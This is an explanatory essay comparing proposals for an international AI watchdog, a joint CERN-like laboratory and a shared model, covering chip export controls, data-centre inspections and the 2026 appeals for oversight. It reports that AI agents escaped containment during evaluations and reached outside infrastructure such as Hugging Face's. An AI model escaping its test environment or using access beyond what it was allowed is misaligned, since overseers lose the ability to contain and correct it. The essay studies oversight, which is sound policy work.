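# An international AI watchdog, a joint AI laboratory and a shared model: can they be combined?

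## What a watchdog, a joint laboratory and a shared model would each do

Proposals for international governance of advanced AI tend to involve one of two bodies. A watchdog would set safety rules and check whether states and companies follow them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A joint laboratory would pool money and scientists from several states, as CERN does for particle physics. In the most ambitious plans, the laboratory would build one advanced model for all its members to use. Much the same governments would have to found and pay for both bodies, which raises the question of whether the body that polices advanced AI should also build it.

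### Frontier AI, compute, weights and verification

Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Which systems qualify changes quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues remarked in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A watchdog responsible for frontier AI would have to keep updating which systems it covers.

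Developers train such models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips in data centres. This computing power, known as compute, interests regulators because a few countries dominate the supply of chips and of rented computing, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But controls on compute weaken as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a training run costing $100 million would cost $1 million four years later. The estimate rests on 2022 and 2023 studies of chip prices and image-recognition software, and the pace for today's models may well differ. Any steady fall would still bring a given capability within reach of more developers.

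Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called its weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and nobody can recall them once they leave the developer's control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Developers who want to keep control hold the weights on their own servers and let outsiders send queries through an interface (an API), which the developers can shut off. According to Ho and colleagues, researchers can design tests and stage mock attacks through an API alone, but they need weights to study a model's inner workings, though perhaps not those of the newest model.

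Verification is the use of technical and legal means to check that a party does what it has agreed to do, and it can be mild or very intrusive. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, states report on themselves. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, examines whether governments have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. For AI, some observers have asked about going as far as inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as checks become more intrusive, because states fear that inspectors will expose their secrets and that rivals will cheat anyway. They point to arms control, where negotiators struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention.

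A watchdog that examined only finished products would have been too late to prevent some accidents in 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) escaped containment during an OpenAI evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic separately reported that systems under evaluation had reached third-party systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update points out that these incidents happened during testing, before the systems had reached any customer.

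### Eight functions and four institutions

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international bodies might perform, in two families, and assign them to four model institutions.

| Family | Function | What the work consists of | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and diffusion | Safety research | Studying how models fail or lend themselves to misuse, and how to prevent it | AI Safety Project |
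| Research and diffusion | Consensus on opportunities and risks | Assessing the science so that governments share an understanding of it | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Research and diffusion | Frontier development | Building cutting-edge systems | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Research and diffusion | Access | Distributing systems, with the education and infrastructure needed to use them | Frontier AI Collaborative |
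| Rulemaking and enforcement | Standards | Guidelines on how to develop, deploy and regulate AI | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Rulemaking and enforcement | Help with implementation | Assistance to states that adopt the standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Rulemaking and enforcement | Monitoring | Audits, evaluations, certificates and licences | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
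| Rulemaking and enforcement | Control of inputs | Managing or monitoring models, compute and data | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

The watchdog is the Governance Organization, which would have all the enforcement functions. Ho and colleagues are firm that it would set standards but much more tentative about monitoring, which they say it "may" do. The Commission would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts assess evidence without prescribing policy.

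The table splits the joint laboratory's work between two institutions, the AI Safety Project and the Collaborative. Ho and colleagues model the AI Safety Project on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own engineers and a lot of compute, but it would get advanced models through agreements with the companies that built them. The Collaborative might develop models itself, or it might buy access from companies, much as the partnership Gavi negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries. A politician who calls for "a CERN for AI" could therefore mean a safety institute that never trains a frontier model, or a public competitor to the largest AI companies.

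Ho and colleagues also rate each function against four goals: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk. Standards and help with implementation are rated "yes" for both harmonisation and safety. Monitoring and control of inputs are rated "yes" for geopolitical risk. Safety research and frontier development, the core of a laboratory's work, are the only two functions without a "yes" for any goal; their highest rating is "maybe". These ratings are the judgement of eleven authors in 2023, not measurements. Three of the eleven worked at Google DeepMind and two had ties to OpenAI, and a public developer would compete with both companies. Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping is the best one, and they can imagine a single institution taking on several of the roles.

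### The IAEA, CERN and ICAO

These designs are mostly modelled on three existing organisations. Siegele's *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, in The Economist's outlook for 2024, describes them as a nuclear cop (the IAEA), a research outfit (CERN) and a standards-setter (the International Civil Aviation Organization, or ICAO).

The IAEA's *Statute*, its founding treaty, came into force on 29 July 1957, less than four years after US President Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the United Nations. The agency has to promote peaceful nuclear technology as well as guard against its military use. Its safeguards are inspections and accounting that check for diversion to weapons. Inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data", but only in the agency's own projects and where states have accepted safeguards. When inspectors find a breach, the agency's board reports it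 to the UN Security Council. The board can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for its materials back, and the member states can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

The IAEA, the strongest existing model for an AI watchdog, can inspect only what each state has agreed to show it, so its access varies from country to country. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors visit the nuclear sites that a state has declared. Snap inspections of undeclared sites require a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, which a state may decline to sign. Saudi Arabia has not signed it. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, a text drafted in 2026 would let inspectors visit covered Saudi sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, but would give them no such right elsewhere.

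CERN was established on 29 September 1954, when its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) entered into force. The treaty limits CERN to running laboratories and organising research cooperation, bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member state has one vote in the governing council and pays according to its national income. CERN has no authority over physics done elsewhere, and members do not have to disclose information they consider sensitive for their security.

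ICAO is a United Nations agency that dates from 1944 and has 193 member states. It helps governments agree on technical standards for aviation, which each government then writes into its own rules. ICAO calls applying them "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". Since 1999 it has run mandatory audits, which, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, examine a government's laws, resources and capacity to supervise, not airlines or airports. Pressure to comply comes from other members. Ho and colleagues note that states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, and they suggest that states might restrict imports of AI in a similar way.

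"Watchdog" covers two different jobs. An international body modelled on ICAO would audit a country's AI regulator without entering any company's data centre, while one modelled on the IAEA would send its staff inside.

Neither pattern fits AI exactly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the standard objections to the comparison: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because we can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. Politicians make the comparison too. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported one such appeal just before world leaders gathered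 at the UN in September.

### Three meanings of "sharing a model"

States might share a model by building it together, by having access to it, or by accepting it as the only one allowed. Advocates sometimes switch between these meanings, even though each would place very different obligations on states.

States that build together pool money, chips and staff and govern the result jointly. CERN is the obvious precedent, but a joint AI laboratory could not adopt its rule on publishing results unchanged, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model would give the model to everyone. Ho and colleagues therefore want tight restrictions on where a Collaborative's weights can go. Under such restrictions, a member state that paid for a tenth of a model might only be able to send it queries.

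Access requires much less. A government, hospital or company can use a model that it had no part in building, though the value of this depends on the terms. Ho and colleagues note that when private firms set the terms, the model may work poorly in the local language, cost too much, or come with access too shallow for local developers to adapt it. Foreign customers can also lose access without having any say in the decision. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, for 18 days according to Biometric Update. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, adds that Washington began restoring Anthropic's most capable model by clearing it for about a hundred institutions,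 all American.

The most demanding arrangement is an exclusive joint laboratory, which alone could build AI systems above a set level of capability. All other developers, public or private, would be forbidden to build them. This resembles the American plans of the 1940s for atomic energy that Hatz recounts, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan. Under those plans, nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

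Exclusivity also requires a watchdog. States can build a model together while their own companies train rival ones, and they can rent access without joining anything. But a ban on rival models would have little effect unless somebody checked the world's data centres for forbidden training runs. The inspectors need not belong to the laboratory, but they must have powers of entry, which states have found very hard to grant.

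### What exists in late 2026

National bodies do most of the hands-on testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the large developers. Accascina asks why the assurance these tests give two countries should not be available to the other 191.

The European Union has gone further by placing binding legal duties on developers through its AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on makers of general-purpose models. The Commission is the nearest thing to a watchdog above the level of a single state, but its authority comes from EU law and covers only the EU's market.

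The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first global assessment in Geneva in July 2026. The panel does roughly the work that Ho and colleagues imagined for their Commission, assessing evidence but not inspecting laboratories. It has since called the Hugging Face episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. China has sponsored a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. At the organization's first summit, in Beijing, Iran's delegates pressed for an ethics department, affordable access to models and computing power, and limits on military use, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

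No international body can inspect a frontier AI laboratory. Accascina wrote in July that none had technical staff able to examine a laboratory's work, that no multilateral arrangement existed for evaluating training runs, and that countries had no shared system for reporting incidents. His article is an opinion piece arguing for a UN testing unit, but later news gives no reason to doubt his description. In November, Biometric Update reported that the division of responsibilities and the power to enforce them were among the questions still unsettled. The UN General Assembly will discuss responsible AI on 15 December at an informal plenary meant to build support for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

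## The case for a watchdog without a laboratory

Some campaigners would create only the watchdog. They argue that AI companies already neglect many known precautions, and that another research centre would identify more without making anyone take them. They want states to agree on a few "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then to set up a body that inspects developers for compliance.

The argument assumes that weak enforcement and a lack of political will hold back AI safety more than a lack of research does. It also assumes that catastrophic harm could come within months or years, so governments should start with whatever works fastest. People who reject either assumption may well prefer a laboratory. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system safe, for instance, inspectors will have no reliable standard to check it against.

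The campaigners object to every kind of joint laboratory. Merging the leading AI companies and imposing a pause on everyone else might well make AI safer, but they doubt that rival chief executives would agree to it. A new public laboratory would be easier to found, but they estimate that it would run two or three generations behind the companies, which could carry on as before. A centre for safety research could not make companies use its findings. By contrast, they say, governments know how to create regulators, and the EU set up its AI Office without much trouble.

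Red lines also have the backing of more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly's 2025 session. Segerie (2026), who initiated the call and runs the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, counts twelve Nobel laureates among the signatories. The drafters considered asking for an inspectorate too, but left it out because they thought red lines alone would attract more support.

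The campaigners argue that history supports reaching an agreement first and creating the institution second. The EU followed that order, passing its AI Act before it had defined every technical threshold and setting up the AI Office afterwards. With nuclear weapons the institution came first, although the campaigners claim otherwise. The IAEA opened in 1957 with narrow safeguards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed about a decade later (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The nuclear precedent suggests that governments could found a modest inspectorate before they agree on what to ban.

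### From common standards to data-centre inspections

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, describes how an International AI Agency might grow in stages. His agency would promote AI as well as police it, and he also wants the United States and its allies to build frontier AI together. But the inspection scheme does not depend on the agency promoting AI or on the allies building it together.

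The proposal starts with national law. A developer planning a very large training run would notify its government, submit a risk assessment, protect the weights against theft and let independent testers examine the model before release. In time, a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches. The rules would apply to runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that make up training), a threshold Belfield expects governments to raise over time. He would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

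The international agency would harmonise these national rules and check that states follow them. To prepare for this, national AI security institutes would test the same generation of models and compare methods. Countries would have a common standard once the institutes agree on the best way to test for a given danger, such as help with biological weapons, and each country writes that method into its own rules. Governments would settle the political questions at regular summits, above all how much risk makes a model unacceptable.

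The agency would then compare companies' reports with other evidence. Some checks are clerical, such as whether a company published the safety policy it promised. Others need outside testers. If a company's policy requires a certain level of cybersecurity for models of a certain capability, the agency can check whether independent auditors found that level. It can also check whether the developer notified the right government of a new model and shared its test results. Belfield expects a light workload because he assumes a big jump to a new generation will come only every year or two. Inspectors would be much busier if developers released stronger versions every few months.

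Remote monitoring would come next. An auditor would send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the company would keep its secrets. A government could use the same checks at home before letting an international body run them.

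On-site inspection is the last step. Belfield would limit it to the largest data centres, where inspectors would open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. He expects resistance. Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked arms control agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The IAEA got its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s.

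This timetable is hard to reconcile with the campaigners' second premise. Belfield says his institutions may take "years or decades" to build, whereas the campaigners fear a catastrophe much sooner. Only the early steps (shared tests and comparing reports) could start quickly, and even those need governments' permission. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. An agency that relied on national institutes for its evidence would lose that evidence during any such block.

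### The Secure Chips Agreement

An inspectorate also needs a way to put pressure on states that stay out or break the rules, and Belfield proposes using the supply of chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, member states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that came into compliance could buy chips again. He takes the idea from Article III of the NPT, which places restrictions on exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

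The supply chain makes this more plausible than it sounds. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, and the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each sensitive good covered by the nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Stockpiling would help a buyer only briefly, because newer chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive. Few buyers would notice the controls, because only about one chip in 400,000 is of the relevant kind, according to an estimate by Belfield and his co-authors.

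He would build up the agreement gradually from the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022:

- Member states give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its sales in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with.
- Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder has to answer for a missing chip. Auditors make random visits.
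- Manufacturers build in security features. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which reveals whether it is where its owner claims. Another makes the chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a valid digital certificate.
- Member states stop selling large quantities to countries outside the agency.

Belfield concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling, spur other countries to make their own chips, and divide the world into states that are allowed advanced AI and states that are not. Critics of the NPT make the last of these complaints about nuclear weapons. He replies that the American export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded states a way back in. That is a fair answer to anyone who accepts the existing controls, but it does not show that the embargo would work against the United States or China, where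 it matters most. To punish the United States, a country such as Taiwan or the Netherlands would have to cut off its most powerful ally. China was already under the controls when Belfield wrote, and he thought the agency would probably start without it. The threat would matter most to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many advanced chips but do not lead in developing models.

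### Certifying countries, inspecting projects or forbidding the work

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation which, as Belfield describes it, would certify whole jurisdictions. It would be modelled on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force. Belfield's agency would instead examine projects, meaning particular companies and data centres. He sees the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and an agency could start by certifying countries and later send in inspectors.

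Governments would find certification easier to accept than inspection, but its effectiveness would depend on the national regulator. Frontier AI comes from a few large companies in very few countries, and the governments of those countries have strong reasons to be lenient with them. A certifier might approve a well-drafted American or Chinese law and never learn about a data centre that the country's regulator had chosen to overlook. The countries where project inspection would be most useful are also the least likely to allow it.

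The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, has drafted a much more drastic proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, possibly for decades.

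Their agreement would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which Belfield's extra scrutiny begins. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but training some of them again would be illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Without that ban, better algorithms would let developers train ever more capable models within the compute limit.

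The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. The two countries would check each other by their own means as well as through shared inspections. This is closer to Cold War arms control, in which each superpower watched the other with satellites and spies, than to the IAEA. To verify compliance, intelligence and police agencies would first locate existing AI chips, using sources such as sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. It would also monitor how all these chips were used, at first through inspectors with continuous physical access and later through tamper-resistant devices on the chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI), worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored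 facility. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once, and they include a plan for phasing it in.

| | Certifying countries | Inspecting projects | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
| Object of the checks | National rules and regulators | Companies and large data centres | Nearly all AI chips, and some research |
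| Large training runs | Left to national rules | Allowed with safeguards | Forbidden above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who checks | An international organisation | An international agency, building on national institutes | The United States and China, with their coalition |
| Pressure on outsiders | No non-proliferation treaty behind it | Loss of access to advanced chips | Economic sanctions if incentives fail |

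Scher and colleagues also disagree with the red-line campaigners about research. They think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". They want an enforced halt because this research has not been done, and they would use the time to do it. So someone can support a strong watchdog without thinking research is the lesser problem. But if Scher and colleagues are right, an agency like Belfield's, which would set standards for safe frontier training, would be certifying something nobody knows how to do.

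They acknowledge that, under their proposal, the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some of the enforcement powers could help authoritarian governments. They also admit that the political will does not exist.

### What leaders and scientists asked for in 2026

The public appeals of 2026 ask for much less. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most prominent, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and on governments to coordinate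 standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

The wording does not specify whether the institution would do the verifying itself. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb told Politico that he too would like something similar within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open in case some countries rejected the idea merely because of the UN connection. The appeal does not ask anyone to slow down research. Støre went a little further in the accompanying press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), saying that frontier development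 must go at a pace that lets people stay in control.

WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the idea of an institution the same day. But the appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list. France seems less opposed to the idea than its absence suggests. According to *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, France has called for the world to govern frontier AI as it governed nuclear technology after 1945.

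Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, agrees with the campaigners that the problem is enforcement, but he objects to their plan. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, he said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, and companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to apply the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. For anyone who thinks the danger is close, this is a serious alternative to a new international body, but it would reach only the companies that those governments are able and willing to prosecute.

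The scientists' letter of 13 October is narrower and more technical. Its 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are mainly concerned with containment, the barriers that keep an AI system inside its test environment. They want developers to start by air-gapping models capable of cyberattacks (cutting them off from outside networks). According to the letter, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, an international body would standardise safer ways of giving such models wider access. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them for eventual publication.

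The letter does not include inspection among this body's tasks. Developers would report their own failures, so a company that concealed one might well escape notice. The signatories also don't think the research is finished, since they call for better alignment methods and stronger test environments. A register of incidents would still be useful. Investigators could learn from failures at every company, and governments would have a shared record to argue from, which they lacked after the Hugging Face breach in July.

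Experts disagree about how much the breach reveals about AI itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and CNA reports his view that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures. The signatories partly agree with him, calling some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. This hardly weakens their case, because safety standards are meant to prevent careless engineering. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, raised a better objection when she told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. If she is right, Europe needs no new body for its own market, though the act does not protect people elsewhere.

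The heads of the leading companies have asked for a watchdog too. Earlier in the year, at the India AI Impact Summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an institution modelled on the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for red lines with enforcement. These statements make it harder for governments to say that the industry would never accept oversight. But they require nothing of the companies until somebody creates the institution, and the commitments the companies have signed are weaker. The White House accord of September, which all three companies joined, is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.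 According to an article in Lawfare, Hassabis has also backed a "CERN for AI".

### Three objections to an IAEA for AI

Critics attacked the nuclear comparison as soon as Altman and Guterres took it up in 2023. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that the two fields were very different. Belfield sorts the criticisms into three groups and answers each.

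**States do not agree on the risk.** Critics say that the main powers shared a view of the nuclear danger by 1957 and have no similar shared view of AI. Belfield replies that the leading states agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, even though scientists remain divided about future models. He expects systematic testing to narrow the disagreement by replacing speculation with evidence about what a given model can do.

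Events have partly proved him right. The leaders who signed the September appeal cited actual break-ins by AI systems, where a few years earlier they could have cited only forecasts. But people can still disagree about what the evidence means, as the dispute between LeCun and the letter's signatories shows. The objection is also stronger against some plans than others. States can share test methods and incident reports with very little agreement, but they need much more to ban a class of models. Scher and colleagues' treaty would require both Washington and Beijing to be convinced that superintelligence might kill everyone.

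**Software is intangible.** Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a model is a file that anyone can copy. Belfield replies that training a model is still a physical process. If the trends he saw in 2024 continue, the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A run of that size, like uranium enrichment, would be very hard to hide.

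For the largest training runs, I find no good answer to this reply in the critics' case as Belfield reports it, but the reply addresses only part of the danger.

Belfield says that his plans would make much less sense if developers learned to spread training over many sites or found much more efficient algorithms. As training gets cheaper, inspectors have to look at smaller installations. He expects the watchdog to monitor five to ten giant companies, whereas Scher and colleagues, who set their limit low to be safe, would have it monitor clusters worth as little as half a million dollars. Counting chips also does little about models that already exist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an evaluation, and an inspector looking for undeclared training runs would have had no reason to stop that evaluation.

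Belfield rejects the objection that the IAEA has failed. He says that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. This is the weakest of his replies. Membership shows that states find the agency acceptable, not that it restrains them.

The harder cases are those where a government decided to resist. The Lawfare article examines how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and concludes that plans for an AI agency must allow for the difficulties both agencies had. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage similarly concludes from Iran's case that inspectors with access to data centres would help but could not by themselves prevent an international crisis over AI.

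"Failed" is too strong a word for the IAEA, which has given governments decades of information they could not otherwise have trusted. But the objection is still awkward for campaigners who say that enforcement is the bottleneck, because the IAEA mostly verifies and leaves it largely to governments to act on what it finds. An AI watchdog modelled on it could report that a company had started a forbidden training run, but would have to rely on a state to stop it.

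## The case for one joint developer and one shared model

Supporters of a joint developer want to end the competition between AI developers, which a watchdog would allow to continue within rules. They want states to build the most advanced AI together in a single project, and most would also bar anyone else from building it.

Demis Hassabis likes the idea, although it could well end the independent work of his own company, Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support a pause in developing bigger models if every other large AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he said, adding that he had always hoped researchers would work together as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can. He described an "international CERN equivalent for AI" where the world's best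 minds, including philosophers and economists, would take "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his answer from a newsletter by the writer Robert Wright.

Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He said international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright thought the promise was easy for Hassabis to make, since nobody expects all his competitors to agree soon. Hassabis also did not say in his answer who would govern the laboratory or whether anyone else could build a rival model, which are the points on which the detailed proposals differ most.

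### The argument for building together

The proposals share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers who compete with each other cut corners on safety.
2. A single project with no close rival can slow down or stop when it runs into danger.
3. If several states control the project, no single state can use it to dominate the rest.
4. States should therefore build the most advanced AI together.

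People in the industry describe the competitive pressure themselves. Hassabis told a Stanford audience that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Belfield attributes the pressure to companies' incentives. Rivals, shareholders and limited cash push a company to release its models quickly, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, adds in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that competition wastes talent, because the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, which may not have the most capable model. He thinks the people who are good at these problems should work on the same system.

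Competitive pressure alone would justify regulation as much as a merger. The case for a merger depends more on the ability to slow down, which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) puts near the top of its list of aims. The research organisation worries about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do much of the work of AI research and progress suddenly accelerates. A project with a monopoly could pause for a few months at a time during one. It could also forbid especially dangerous uses and protect the weights more easily. Brundage argues that if the leading project were far enough ahead, a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether.

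Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, object to any system that examines models only after developers have built them. A model might improve rapidly during training, so they want someone to monitor the training constantly and be able to abort it. They think this requires a monopoly in one tightly controlled facility. That is doubtful, since Belfield's national regulators could also watch a training run and stop it. But stopping it would let a company in another country take the lead, a problem that a sole developer would not face because it would have no competitors.

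How long a project can pause depends on its lead, and a lead costs money. Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought would "gladly" accept in exchange for more control at the end. Anyone who thinks the world mainly needs more time to prepare will find this strange, because the project would have to accelerate first to slow down later. Brundage also concedes that the number and skill of the developers outside his coalition would limit how long it could wait.

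The arguments so far would support a monopoly run by the US government alone. Only the premise about domination is a reason to make the project international. Forethought gives two reasons to think that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single democracy to turn authoritarian. First, each member would fear the others and insist on checks. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want this than one leader picked at random. Belfield adds that rival powers would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president could hardly get a dozen allies and companies to agree to one in secret.

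The protection is much weaker for countries outside the coalition. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that outsiders might restrain a single leading country, and gain access to the model's weights, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. These threats would be less effective against a coalition, which would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain. Joint control that protects members from one another could therefore leave outsiders more exposed.

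### Private, national and allied projects

Whether states should build together also depends on what would happen otherwise. Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven properties, from first (best) to third (worst).

| Property | US-led allies | One government | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | First | Second | Third |
| Safety | First | Second | Third |
| Security against theft | Second | First | Third |
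| Avoiding rivalry | First | Third | Second |
| Keeping the peace | First | Third | Second |
| Resistance to misuse | First | Third | Second |
| Feasibility | Third | Second | First |

A national project ranks first on security because a government can vet staff and guard buildings better than a company can. It ranks last on rivalry and peace because other states would fear it and might race against it or threaten it, and last on misuse because the country's leaders could use it against democracy at home. The allied project ranks first on everything except security and feasibility.

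The ranks are Belfield's own judgement, offered as a contribution to a debate he does not expect to settle. Adding them up would be a mistake, because feasibility deserves more weight than a single row would give it. A project that nobody founds is neither safe nor legitimate. The table also has no column for a project that includes China, an option Belfield considers neither feasible nor desirable. His allied project ranks first for avoiding rivalry, but the two projects it is compared with also leave China out.

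Forethought also considers a global project led by the United Nations, which would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, reducing the danger of a race between blocs. It still prefers a coalition of democracies, mainly because that seems more achievable and would concede less to authoritarian states. Forethought tentatively prefers a joint project to regulated private companies. It expects a joint project to offer a better chance of a monopoly and better security, but also more concentrated power and less innovation.

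### MAGIC: a monopoly by treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues propose the strictest monopoly of the four designs considered here. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have four features:

- It would be exclusive. No other institution could train a model above a set amount of compute, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. By Belfield's figures, that is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.
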